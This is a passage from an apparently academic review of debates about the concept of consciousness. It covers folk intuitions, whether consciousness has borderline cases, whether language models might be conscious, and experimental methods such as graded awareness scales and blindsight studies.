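Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. They suggested that people care instead about valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. A further experiment seemed to support this, since people were readier to say the robot could smell something neutral than that it could smell vomit or bananas. After more experiments, Sytsma gave up this explanation and now thinks people regard colours and pains as qualities that exist outside the mind. The original difference between red and pain still needs explaining.

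The most common objection is that "see red" is ambiguous. A supermarket scanner sees barcodes in that it detects them, and people may have meant only this when they said that the robot Jimmy sees red. In reply, Sytsma and Ozdemir's *No Problem* (2019) reports a new cross-cultural study in which people were asked whether the robot "experienced red", and the average answer did not differ significantly. Chalmers doubts that this phrase is clear enough either. Three later studies support the objection, finding that people group *dreaming* and vivid imagining with states like pain. This may be because dreaming makes people think of how things are for the dreamer, while detecting things in the world makes them think of information.

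The inference itself is also questionable, because someone could have a single concept of experience and still think that a robot has colour experiences but not pains, perhaps because pain seems to need a living body. Wyrwa argues in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* that it is seriously doubtful whether these studies measure what they are meant to, and that the question is still open.

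Even pain, the philosophers' favourite example, is less simple than they assumed. Reuter and Sytsma described badly injured soldiers who deny feeling any pain during the battle and feel it only afterwards. About 70% of people said such a soldier has a pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. In another study, 65% thought a woman who seemed to feel a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it. Many people apparently think of a pain as something in the body that they can fail to notice, or seem to notice when it isn't there. But people who think this are distinguishing the pain from the feeling of it, so the results don't show that they lack a concept of the feeling.

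### Do ordinary people find a hard problem?

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz put the question more directly. People recruited online read that neuroscientists had found activity in the dorsal posterior insula, a brain region, whenever anyone felt pain. They said whether this activity fully explains the properties of pain, and whether the feeling of pain is just this activity. In the first two studies, they answered matching questions about water and H₂O.

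| What people read about pain and the brain | People | "Fully explained" | "Just" brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the activity determines whether pain throbs or stabs | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| The same, a shorter version, or nothing | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| A version saying that the relation is controversial | 60 | 47% | 57% |

In the first study, people's ratings for pain and for water did not differ significantly. In the second, people agreed more readily about water, though a large majority still agreed about pain. In the third, about half of those who explained why they rejected the identity between pain and brain activity seemed to object that the science was incomplete, but the coders often disagreed about how to classify the explanations.

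A fourth study, with 119 people, combined four questions into one score. 41% leaned towards seeing a gap between pain and brain activity, 48% leaned the other way and 11% were in the middle. Those who rated the science as good or complete were less likely to see a gap. Neither a test of reflective thinking nor a measure of how much people attend to their feelings predicted the answers. Díaz concludes that few people think consciousness poses a hard problem, and that those who do are mostly reacting to unfinished science.

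The first conclusion seems too strong, because 41% is a large minority and the answers changed when the text mentioned a controversy. In the fourth study, people on average agreed slightly both that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (4.24 on a seven-point scale) and that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain (4.33). Some may have understood "explain" as "cause", and others may have had no firm opinion.

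The second conclusion depends on a doubtful measure. Díaz tested how well people know their own experiences by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", but someone can disagree with that and still know exactly what a headache is like. People may also have rated the science as poor *because* they thought it left out the feeling.

Other studies point the other way. Sytsma and Snater (2021) asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of them, brain included. The average rating was 4.25 out of 7 for whether the duplicate would feel pain when injured and 3.98 for whether it would dream. On average, people were unsure about a question that physicalists answer with a yes. But the study did not ask whether the duplicate would share physical features such as scars, so some people may have doubted that the copy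 would be exact.

### Is there one obvious category?

Schwitzgebel's definition by example requires readers to settle on a single obvious feature that headaches, tastes, dreams and inner speech share. The linguistic evidence does little to undermine this, since people can notice a similarity they have no word for. The robot studies are a stronger objection, because they suggest that people do not automatically regard how something looks and how something hurts as the same kind of thing.

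Schwitzgebel's examples may avoid the difficulty. He starts with the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, which are not in the world for a robot to detect, and includes dreams, which people do seem to group with pains. He also asks readers to think about their own experiences, whereas Sytsma and Machery asked about a machine. A direct test would give people his two lists and see whether they sort new cases in the same way, but none of these experiments did that.

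Still, "obvious" may be too strong for a category that people recognise only when someone has chosen the examples carefully. Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that there is no compelling evidence that ordinary people believe in phenomenal consciousness, so neither realists nor those who deny its existence can claim common sense for their side. This also weakens Chalmers's appeals to informal surveys, because the people he asked had presumably just heard the problem explained, and the explanation may have taught them the concept.

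## Is there always a yes-or-no answer to whether something is conscious?

Even if everyone used "conscious" only for experience, and agreed that headaches, dreams and tastes are examples of it, the question "Is there any experience here?" might have no right answer for some animals or some moments on the edge of sleep. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are possible.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and ignorance

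A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which she means. A word is vague when a single meaning has blurred edges. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. *From Quantifying Vagueness to Pan-nifty-ism* (Ganesh, 2021) quotes the standard definition, on which a vague term has borderline cases that neither analyzing the concept nor investigating further could settle. Ignorance is different because more facts would remove it, as when we don't know whether a man is bald only because he is wearing a hat.

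"Conscious" seems to be ambiguous, since creature consciousness and state consciousness are different properties. According to *Why 'consciousness' means what it does*, the philosopher Michael Antony accepts that everyday talk uses different notions of consciousness but argues against calling the word ambiguous. Either way, we can say which notion we mean and then ask whether it has borderline cases.

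Whether there is always a yes-or-no answer could matter to physics. On one proposal, a quantum system settles into a definite state when a conscious observer measures it. David Albert objected that nobody can work out exactly what this theory predicts, because "conscious" has no exact meaning. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, explore the theory without endorsing it. They reply that the word's ambiguity is easy to resolve, and that on a widely defended view experience is either definitely present or definitely absent. The second claim needs its own argument, because a word can still be vague after its ambiguity is resolved.

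### The case for a sharp edge

Jonathan Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), uses the common comparison of consciousness to a light, which is still on even when it is very dim. He allows that experience can be more or less intense, or closer to waking or to dreaming, but denies that there could be anything between having some experience and having none.

If there is always a yes-or-no answer, many supposedly borderline cases are not borderline. Someone who wakes up groggy and confused is definitely having an experience, though a confused one. You can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, but you are definitely picturing something. The philosopher Michael Tye once suggested that a tone fading into silence would produce a borderline case. He now thinks the listener has an experience throughout, because by the end she is hearing the silence.

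In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony argues that consciousness has no borderline cases. He thinks that to grasp a vague concept, we must be able to imagine a series of cases that runs gradually from clear non-examples to clear examples. For baldness, we imagine men with less and less hair. For consciousness, he argues, no feature can play the role that hair plays for baldness. Having a point of view can't, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain complexity can't either, because our concept of consciousness doesn't include any connection to brains. Simon objects that someone might think conscious beings must be complex by definition, and complexity comes in degrees.

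Simon's own argument uses zombies, the imaginary physical copies of us that have no experience:

1. If something is a borderline case of a term, some description of it shows competent speakers why it is borderline. In a room of ordinary European men, for example, "five foot ten" does this for "tall".
2. Zombies are conceivable. So any description of a creature's brain or behaviour could, as far as the meanings of the words go, fit something that definitely has no experience. Such a description can't show that a creature is a borderline case.
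3. A description in terms of experience, such as "faint" or "confused", describes an experience, and "borderline conscious" only asserts what we wanted to see.
4. So there are no borderline cases of experience.

This argument doesn't rely on the disputed step from what is conceivable to what is possible. It is therefore a problem for a posteriori physicalists, who accept that zombies are conceivable, but not for functionalists who deny this.

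The first premise is open to doubt. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, replies that people can successfully use a concept without understanding where its boundaries are. He suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that being alive was all or nothing, whereas the truth is closer to the reverse. By Simon's standard, those people had not fully mastered their own words, and Schwitzgebel is willing to say that we have not fully mastered "conscious" either. Antony himself allows that we may develop a graded concept of consciousness as we learn more.

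### Why physicalists have a problem

Most physical accounts of consciousness appeal to something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theory, for instance, a content is conscious when it is available to many systems in the brain at once. A content can be available to more or fewer systems, for more or less time, so there can be borderline cases of wide availability. If consciousness is wide availability, then there can be borderline cases of consciousness too. Antony argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is correct and allows no borderline cases, then the common versions of functionalism and the identity theory are false, as are versions of dualism on which experience accompanies some complex physical state.

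A physicalist could secure a yes-or-no answer in every case by identifying consciousness with an exact property. Mendelovici and Bourget, reviewing Tye's book, imagine a physicalist who sharpens Crick and Koch's proposal by saying that the nerve cells must fire in step between exactly 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 times a second. But nobody could explain why experience should stop just below the lower figure. A tiny physical change would also make what seems to be an enormous difference, between feeling something and feeling nothing. A posteriori physicalists can call that appearance an illusion, but Mendelovici and Bourget count this as a significant further drawback. According to Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, Tye has since argued that endlessly many exact frequencies are equally good candidates, and that because they can't all be consciousness, none of them is.

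A dualist may find exact thresholds easier to accept. Chalmers and McQueen describe a possible basic law under which a system has experience when its integrated information, a mathematically defined quantity, exceeds a certain value. We don't expect a deeper reason for the value of a constant in a basic law. But an identity between experience and a brain process is supposed to add nothing to the physical world, so an arbitrary cut-off is harder to explain.

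Tye used to defend the view that consciousness is vague, but he changed his mind in 2021. He now thinks that the smallest constituents of matter, such as quarks, have a basic property he calls consciousness*, which is all or nothing. Quarks are not conscious, because they don't represent anything. A brain state is conscious when it has consciousness* and also represents something in a way that can guide thought and action. Tye explained in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) that the borderline cases concern only what someone experiences.

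This seems only to move the difficulty. Papineau, in a review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, points out that consciousness* passes from particles to a brain state only when the particles are arranged in the right way, and that Tye admits this can be vague. Mendelovici and Bourget make the same objection. P. D. Magnus, another commenter on the blog post, imagined replacing a person's electrons with electrons from deep space that lack consciousness*. Replacing one or two wouldn't make her unconscious, but would replacing a thousand, or all of them?

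### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel argues that there must be borderline cases of consciousness because the only three alternatives are worse. He thinks anyone who expects consciousness to depend on ordinary biological or functional processes should accept borderline cases.

| Option | Schwitzgebel's assessment |
|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | Hard to believe. Those who accept it will still want some concept for what headaches and dreams share, and that concept will have either sharp or blurred edges |
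| Everything is conscious | Also hard to believe. Unless every scattered collection of particles has its own experience, there is still an edge between the collections that do and those that don't |
| There is a sudden jump | Fits badly with gradual change in brains, growing fetuses and the animal kingdom |
| Some cases are indeterminate | The best choice, though such cases are hard to imagine |

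Water cools gradually and then freezes in a sudden jump, when many of its properties change together. You can then cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. Waking up also brings many changes at once, but it isn't the start of experience, because people dream. Researchers have found no moment in a fetus's development when everything changes together like this. Someone who thinks consciousness begins suddenly could say that memory, attention and behaviour hardly change when it does, but then the jump would make almost no difference to what anyone does.

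Perhaps the jump from not being conscious to being conscious is tiny. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, though it buys nothing, and the simplest conscious creature might similarly have only a speck of experience. Schwitzgebel asks which animal this would be. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. Looking for something with only a speck of experience leads towards things as simple as thermostats, and so almost to the view that everything is conscious.

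The usual objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can imagine a borderline experience. If we try to imagine being a borderline conscious snail, we imagine either some dim experience or none. Schwitzgebel grants this and thinks we should expect it. To imagine an experience is to imagine what it is like, but there is nothing definite that it is like to be in a borderline state. Demanding that we imagine such a state is like refusing to believe in a borderline shade of green until someone shows that it matches a clear sample of green. Similarly, a schoolchild who can't picture *3i* sheep may think imaginary numbers are nonsense, but the mathematics is consistent and physicists use it. Papineau's review offers a similar explanation. If we imagine an experience by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it, then an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would only borderline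 succeed.

Critics also point out that a man with little hair is closer to being borderline bald than a man with none, while a headache and a daydream seem equally far from being unconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that cars, buses and bicycles are equally clear examples of vehicles, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline case.

These replies explain why we would find borderline experience unimaginable if it existed, but they don't show that it exists. For that, Schwitzgebel relies on the premise that consciousness depends on something gradual. He admits that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases could reject this premise instead. Physicalists have a better reason than dualists to accept his conclusion, and they have already had to accept that what we can conceive doesn't always match what exists.

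### Which property does the word name?

Papineau finds another kind of indeterminacy. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* (2003), he considers how scientists could find out what pain is. They would look for a property that people's brains have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. Research can rule out many candidates, but Papineau thinks more than one will always remain. For example, if a certain chemical process always occurs when people are in pain, so does the more abstract pattern of causes and effects that the process produces, and either might be pain.

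To tell whether consciousness depends on a creature's causal pattern or its physical makeup, scientists would need a creature that has only one of the two. Papineau imagines a silicon copy of a human being, with the same causal pattern but different chemistry. If you pricked it with a pin, it would say "I am in pain" whether or not it felt anything, because its causal pattern guarantees the words. He argues that we can trust each other's reports because other people are physically like us in the relevant ways. If men and women turned out to have different nerve-cell mechanisms for pain that worked identically, women could no longer be sure that men meant the same thing by "pain".

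Levine used a similar case to argue that we might never know whether aliens feel pain. Papineau concludes instead that there is nothing further to know, since our concept of pain doesn't settle which property it refers to. He compares the concept to a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. When a petroleum product that looked and worked the same arrived, probably nothing in the word's past use settled whether it applied to the new product. *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of Papineau's earlier book on the topic, reports his view that even an omniscient God could not decide whether a cat is conscious.

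It is unclear whether the petroleum product is whale oil because the word might name either of two kinds of thing, not because the product lies partway along a scale, as a borderline bald man does. Papineau holds that nothing is vague for the octopus itself, and that the open question is whether our concept covers the state it is in. This goes further than the argument he later makes with Brown, in which the only thing physicalists and illusionists leave unsettled is whether conscious states must be non-physical.

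Schwitzgebel sees little room for this kind of indeterminacy. He thinks "conscious" refers to the obvious feature his examples share, so the word picks out one physical property even if we don't know which. Antony also rejects Papineau's argument, in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006). Schwitzgebel's reply works if the obvious feature is one thing. But if a chemical process and a causal pattern are both present in every example, more human examples won't show which one the word refers to. Someone who wants a definite answer about the silicon copy has to claim that attending to a pain somehow picks out one of the two, and physicalists find it hard to explain how.

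### Does vagueness mean that consciousness does not exist?

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, draws a more radical conclusion from the imprecision of the word, and tries to reach it without relying on intuitions or analogies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "there is something it is like to be it", are imprecise. Even someone who understood every detail of a computer program could not use them to decide whether it is conscious.
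2. Questions such as "Is this program conscious?" assume that there is a correct answer.
3. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
4. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort all things by whether, and to what extent, they have it.
5. Nobody could sort all things by an imprecisely defined property.
6. So consciousness does not exist.

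The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth step's definition of existence, which implies that brightness, wetness and baldness don't exist either, since nobody could sort every lamp into bright and not bright. Anthis accepts this and adds that these things do exist in the looser, everyday sense, as clusters of similar cases. This makes the conclusion much less surprising than it sounds. If consciousness fails to exist only in the sense in which baldness does, some people can still be plainly conscious, just as some are plainly bald. Chalmers needs only one clear case of experience to ask why experience accompanies brain activity.

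Anthis also gives a weaker definition, which requires only that we could sort the vast majority of things, and thinks the argument works with either. Under the weaker definition, a few borderline cases, such as snails, would not matter. Consciousness would fail the test only if its definition left most things undecided. Both definitions also mention the extent to which something has a property. A man who is going bald might count as bald to some extent, so it isn't clear that vagueness alone is enough to fail the test.

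The argument therefore depends mainly on its first step. Antony and Simon think that experience is sharp, meaning that something either has it or doesn't. Chalmers could say that someone who knew everything would know what it is like to be the program, if it is like anything, and so could easily tell whether it is conscious. Anthis replies that introspection acquaints each of us with a single case and doesn't reveal a property that others might share. If someone points to one shape on a page and calls it a "baltad" with no further definition in mind, no amount of research could show which other shapes are baltads.

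Consciousness resembles baltads only if headaches, tastes and dreams have nothing in common except that we have pointed at them. Most people think they do have something in common. Anthis gives reasons to distrust this intuition, such as that it flatters us, but these reasons don't establish that there is no common feature. Anthis concedes that readers who reject the definition of existence may take the paper to ask whether consciousness is vaguer than we think. The paper makes a better case for that vagueness than for the claim that consciousness doesn't exist. Anthis also separates this claim from the proposal that scientists should drop the word "consciousness", which the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine supports on other grounds.

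### Waking from an anaesthetic

When a patient is coming round after an operation and a relative asks whether she is conscious yet, part of the doubt about the answer comes from ambiguity in the question. The relative may want to know whether she is awake and responsive, which a nurse can check, or whether she is having any experiences, which might have begun some time ago.

Most of the remaining doubt about whether someone is conscious comes from ignorance. Schwitzgebel notes that people can apparently sometimes be conscious under general anaesthesia, and a patient who remembers nothing afterwards may have forgotten. Better brain measures could help with such cases. But the brain networks involved don't all change at the same time, even if sudden changes are common. If experience depends on enough of them working together, there may be short periods when it is indeterminate whether the patient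 is having any experience. If she later remembers feeling muddled, she isn't remembering such a period, because feeling muddled is already an experience.

### An octopus

An octopus can be awake and responsive, so there is little doubt that it has creature consciousness. But people who ask whether it is conscious usually want to know whether it feels anything, for example when it is injured. The ambiguity between these two senses is easy to clear up.

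We don't know how an octopus's nervous system works or which theory of consciousness is right. On Schwitzgebel's view, the theory determines which animals are borderline cases of consciousness. If consciousness requires flexible learning of the kind bees show, land snails and slugs may be borderline, and an octopus is probably a clear case of a conscious animal. If it requires sophisticated self-representation, even social mammals and birds may be borderline, and an octopus might not be conscious at all.

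If Papineau is right, learning more would not be enough to settle whether an octopus feels pain. We might find that it shares the general causal pattern of human pain but not the chemistry or detailed wiring, and our concept of pain might not determine which of these matters. It would then be indeterminate what "pain" refers to, even if the octopus's state was definite.

### A language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and such programs run today's chatbots. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, assess whether current ones could have experiences. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as critical:

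- how a system behaves
- what it computes
- its internal causal structure
- its organisation as a living body
- its relations with its environment.

For each level, Chandaria and colleagues list indicators and ask how well language models meet them. An assessor then estimates how likely each level is to be the critical one, and a statistical model combines these judgements into an overall probability. The method gives sensible answers for a human being and a thermostat. For language models, the probability ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8 depending on the assessor's assumptions, and the choice of level matters as much as the evidence about the models. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not how likely the models are to be conscious.

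The question "Is it conscious?" is somewhat ambiguous, more because of "it" than "conscious". Someone who asks this about a chatbot might mean the model, the hardware that runs it, a single conversation or a "virtual instance" that persists across conversations, a distinction Chandaria and colleagues cite from Chalmers. Whether something is conscious may also be vague. Schwitzgebel points out in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* that engineers could build a system that makes information available to only some of its parts. If consciousness depends on wide availability, such a system might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

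Giving a probability that a program is conscious makes sense if one level is the critical one and we don't yet know which, as Chandaria and colleagues assume in their model. Anthis calls the claim that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious incoherent, arguing that no fact could make it right. Papineau's argument gives a more specific reason to doubt that there is a critical level to discover. Our main evidence about experience is human reports, which can't be used to identify the level that matters because all five levels are present together in humans. If our concept of experience doesn't settle the question either, then even if engineers learned everything about what a language model does and how it does it, the assessors at either end of the range would have no reason to move closer together.

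## How do scientists identify conscious states without an agreed definition?

Most scientists who study consciousness have not waited for an agreed definition. Their usual approach goes back to *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), in which Crick and Koch declined to define the word. They wrote that everyone has a rough idea of what it means, and that a formal definition would probably mislead people until scientists understood the problem much better. When they later repeated the point, they invited anyone who thought it a cop-out to try defining "gene".

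Francis Crick and Christof Koch made two assumptions instead of defining consciousness. The first was that at any moment some active brain processes accompany consciousness and others don't, so scientists can ask how they differ. The second, more tentative assumption was that all forms of consciousness, from pain to seeing, depend on one basic mechanism or a few. They set aside the questions of what consciousness is for, whether octopuses and flies have it, and whether red looks the same to different people. They started with vision because it works similarly in humans and other primates and scientists already knew a lot about it.

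### Comparing the seen with the unseen

This led to the contrastive method. An experimenter might flash the same faint word many times, so that the viewer sees it on some trials and misses it on others. Because the word doesn't change, it can't explain why her brain behaves differently when she sees it. Brain activity that regularly accompanies seeing the word is a candidate for the "neural correlate" of the experience. Other experiments compare a person's overall states, such as waking and dreamless sleep.

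The method assumes that the experimenter has sorted the trials correctly before looking at the brain. It also assumes that the remaining difference is consciousness itself, when it might be something that leads to consciousness or follows from it. For example, a viewer who sees the word also remembers it and gets ready to press a button. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, point out that activity in the front of the brain shrinks when people don't have to report anything, which is a difficulty for theories that give this area a central role. Comparisons between waking and sleep have a similar problem, because arousal and attention change along with experience.

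People can usually identify a stimulus they see more accurately than one they miss, which suggests that the seen stimulus produces a stronger signal in the brain. Some researchers think experimenters should remove this difference before drawing conclusions about consciousness. Schwitzgebel's *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* disputes this. Who is right seems to depend on what experience is. If a strong signal is part of what makes a state conscious, evening out the signals removes some of what the experimenter is looking for.

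Crick and Koch hoped that findings would gradually sharpen the concept of consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025) think this has not fully happened. They argue that the strategy produced useful experiments but never settled which features of consciousness are essential to it, and that it tied the concept to human brains.

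### Ways of sorting the trials

Researchers have several ways to decide whether someone was conscious of a stimulus.

| Measure | The person counts as conscious of the stimulus if | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no report | she says she saw it | She may say "no" to a faint experience |
| Forced choice | she identifies it better than chance when she has to choose | Unconscious processing may guide her choice |
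| Confidence ratings or bets | she is surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones | She may have good hunches without any experience |
| Graded scale | she rates her experience above "not seen" | The result depends on where researchers put the cut-off |
| No-report design | she shows a sign, such as an eye movement, that went with reports in earlier tests | It inherits any mistakes in those reports |

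The best-known graded scale is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard published in 2004. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) describes its development. Volunteers saw triangles, circles and squares for 16 to 192 milliseconds and created their own scales for how clear the experience was. They generally agreed on four points: not seen, a weak glimpse ("something was there but I had no idea what it was"), an almost clear image and a clear image.

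Being confident in a judgement about what one sees isn't the same as seeing it clearly. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* mentions a man who said he could not see colours after brain damage but could still tell them apart well. His confidence closely matched his accuracy, so a measure based on confidence would count him as conscious of the colours, while one based on his own description would not.

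### One set of trials, two answers

Tests of a patient known as SL show how much the choice of measure matters. A stroke had destroyed her left primary visual cortex, leaving her blind in the right half of her visual field. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) flashed a red or green disc in her blind area 320 times. Each time, she chose a colour and then said whether she had perceived it or guessed.

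SL said she had guessed on 318 of the 320 trials, but she was right on about 192 of those (60%), when guessing would give about 159. Luck would produce a score that good less than once in a thousand attempts. On these trials, she was conscious of the colours if judged by her forced-choice answers but not if judged by her own report.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the graded scale, and the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction.

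| Colour trials | What SL said | Accuracy | Conscious by her report? | Conscious by forced choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 318 trials | "Guessed" | 60% | No | Yes |
| Second experiment, 187 trials | "Brief glimpse" | 51% | Yes | No |

The experiments also tested tilt, brightness and two kinds of motion. Across all five features, SL reported some awareness on 11% of trials when she answered yes or no and on 65% when she used the scale. In the second experiment she did better than chance only at telling light discs from dark ones, and then only when she reported some experience. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that she has conscious but degraded vision.

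The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. She answered yes or no to whether she had perceived the particular feature, but used the scale to rate how clear her visual experience was, and someone can glimpse a disc without seeing its colour. In the brightness test she reported having no experience on only about 3 of 320 trials, too few to show whether she could have succeeded without any. In the other four tests she no longer did better than chance, so these results can't show whether her earlier success depended on experience.

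Overgaard and colleagues had compared the same two kinds of report in a patient called GR, who had to identify triangles, circles and squares in her blind area. With yes-or-no reports, she said she had seen 7 of 33 figures and correctly identified 6 of them, along with 12 of the 26 "unseen" ones. With the scale, her answers were more accurate when her experience was clearer, as in her healthy visual field. If only "clear image" ratings counted as seeing, her results on the scale looked like blindsight again. If "almost clear" ratings counted too, they looked like ordinary conscious vision. But the numbers are small, and someone guessing among three figures would get about 9 of 26 right, so 12 could easily be luck.

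### Is blindsight really blind?

Researchers have long treated blindsight as one of the clearest cases of perception without consciousness. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that people with blindsight do see, faintly and strangely, but are very reluctant to call it seeing. He draws on signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence.

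According to signal detection theory, the visual system produces a signal of varying strength on every trial, even when there is nothing to see. A real stimulus raises the average strength. A person's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages with and without a stimulus, measured in standard deviations. The person answers "yes, I saw something" when the signal exceeds a cut-off, which they can set high or low without changing their sensitivity.

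Suppose the average signal is 0 without a stimulus and 1.5 standard deviations higher with one. A neutral cut-off would be halfway between the two, at 0.75. Researchers found that the blindsight patient GY's cut-off was about 2 standard deviations above neutral, which here would be 2.75. Only about 11% of real stimuli would produce a signal that strong, so GY would deny seeing nearly nine out of ten.

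If the patient instead has to say which of two moments contained the stimulus, he no longer needs a cut-off, because he can choose the moment with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so he is right about 86% of the time. A single faint signal can therefore explain both the denials and the accurate choices.

For moving stimuli, GY's sensitivity was the same in the two kinds of test, as Phillips's view predicts. For still stimuli, it was lower when he had to answer yes or no, as if he could use information when guessing that he could not use when reporting. Phillips replies that GY's cut-off for saying yes may have shifted from trial to trial, which would make his sensitivity seem lower than it was.

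In another experiment, GY had to say where a striped pattern was *not*. When the pattern was easy to make out, he wrongly chose its actual position 62% of the time, almost as often as when asked to find it (64%). The experimenters concluded that the information was unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it to avoid the pattern. Phillips suggests that GY chose the side with the stronger signal unless he thought he had definitely seen the pattern, which he almost never did. This is possible, but it would be a rather odd way to follow simple instructions.

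Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* replies with an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side to make him equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, which suggests that he was not simply being cautious on the blind side. However, he was worse there at betting on his right answers and not his wrong ones.

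Phillips points out that equal accuracy doesn't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver, for example, can tell which traffic light is on by its position. If GY's experiences on the blind side were unlike normal seeing, he might reasonably be more reluctant to call them seeing. But Michel and Lau argue that a vague sense that something is there can't explain how a patient tells a horizontal line from a vertical one. To explain that, the experience would have to include the line's direction, and they see no good evidence that it does.

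They also question what a high cut-off means. Brain cells that respond to elephants probably fire now and then while you read this page, but you don't have a faint experience of an elephant. The brain may therefore have its own threshold, below which a signal produces no experience. If so, GY's high cut-off might reflect a lack of experience and not just reluctance to report one. Several illusions change the measured cut-off when they seem to change what people perceive, so a shift in the cut-off doesn't always come from how people choose to answer. A patient's answers alone don't show whether the brain's threshold or the patient's standard for reporting has moved.

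Michel and Lau ask their opponents what would count as genuine blindsight. If any difference in the cut-off is by definition only a difference in reporting, then awareness could never differ between two conditions with the same sensitivity, and blindsight would be impossible regardless of the evidence. Treating every sincere "no" as proof that a patient lacked awareness would be the opposite mistake, because a patient who was merely reluctant to say "yes" would then have blindsight by definition.

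Phillips accepts that independent evidence of a threshold in perception itself would make the two explanations more evenly matched, so he does not rule blindsight out by definition. The matched-accuracy result seems to me the hardest for him to explain, but neither side has a measure of GY's experience that the other accepts. Until someone finds one, researchers can't safely use blindsight as a clear example of unconscious vision when they compare conscious and unconscious cases.

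### How well the method predicts the result

If measures can disagree this much, supporters of different theories might each find evidence for their own theory by using different methods. Yaron, Melloni and colleagues tested this in *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database* (2021, final version 2022), a review of 412 experiments published between 2001 and 2019 whose authors had interpreted the results as supporting or challenging at least one of four theories.

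| Theory | Experiments that discussed it | What the supporting experiments studied | Did people have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | 224 | Particular experiences in 73% | Yes in 58% |
| Recurrent processing | 140 | Particular experiences in 97% | Yes in 80% |
| Integrated information | 101 | Overall condition, such as sleep or waking, in 79% | No in 85% |
| Higher-order | 12 | Particular experiences in 100% | Yes in 100% |

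The researchers trained a computer program to predict which theory an experiment's findings would support, using only its methods. They left out higher-order theory because it had too few experiments. The program was right 80% of the time. A program using only how often each theory received support would have been right 68% of the time, so including the methods removed about two fifths of the errors. Medical Xpress (2022) therefore went too far in reporting that the scientists' choice of method "actually determined the result".

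The most useful predictor of which theory an experiment supported was whether it studied a person's overall condition or a particular experience. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, their advantage over chance mostly disappeared. They could not predict the supported theory better than chance in experiments on overall condition, and in experiments on particular experiences they were right at most 63% of the time, against a chance level of 57%. These analyses used fewer experiments and only some of the information about methods, so they could have missed a bias. Still, much of the effect may come from theorists studying different things under the name "consciousness". Experiments that compare waking with anaesthesia address something close to creature consciousness, while those that compare seen words with unseen ones address state consciousness.

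Other findings look more like bias. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, 35% were designed to test a theory's predictions, and 7% compared the predictions of different theories. Global workspace theory predicts that consciousness arises later after a stimulus than recurrent processing theory does. Among experiments designed to test a theory, the relevant brain activity was reported at 340 milliseconds on average in those supporting global workspace theory and at 228 in those supporting recurrent processing theory. Yaron and colleagues relied on the experimenters' own interpretations, so their review doesn't show which interpretations were sound. The next section covers a direct test of two rival theories, published in 2025.

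*An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers of 249 people to an online survey in early 2018. About 43% of them were experts on consciousness by the survey's definition. While 78% thought the science was making progress, 34% thought it less rigorous than other parts of neuroscience and only 8% thought it more rigorous. Experts did not rate its rigour higher than non-experts did. Global workspace theory was most often chosen as the most promising theory, with about 28%, while non-experts preferred integrated information theory (22% of them). The researchers recruited people through social media, so the sample probably overrepresents those already interested in the subject.

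### Treating experience as a natural kind

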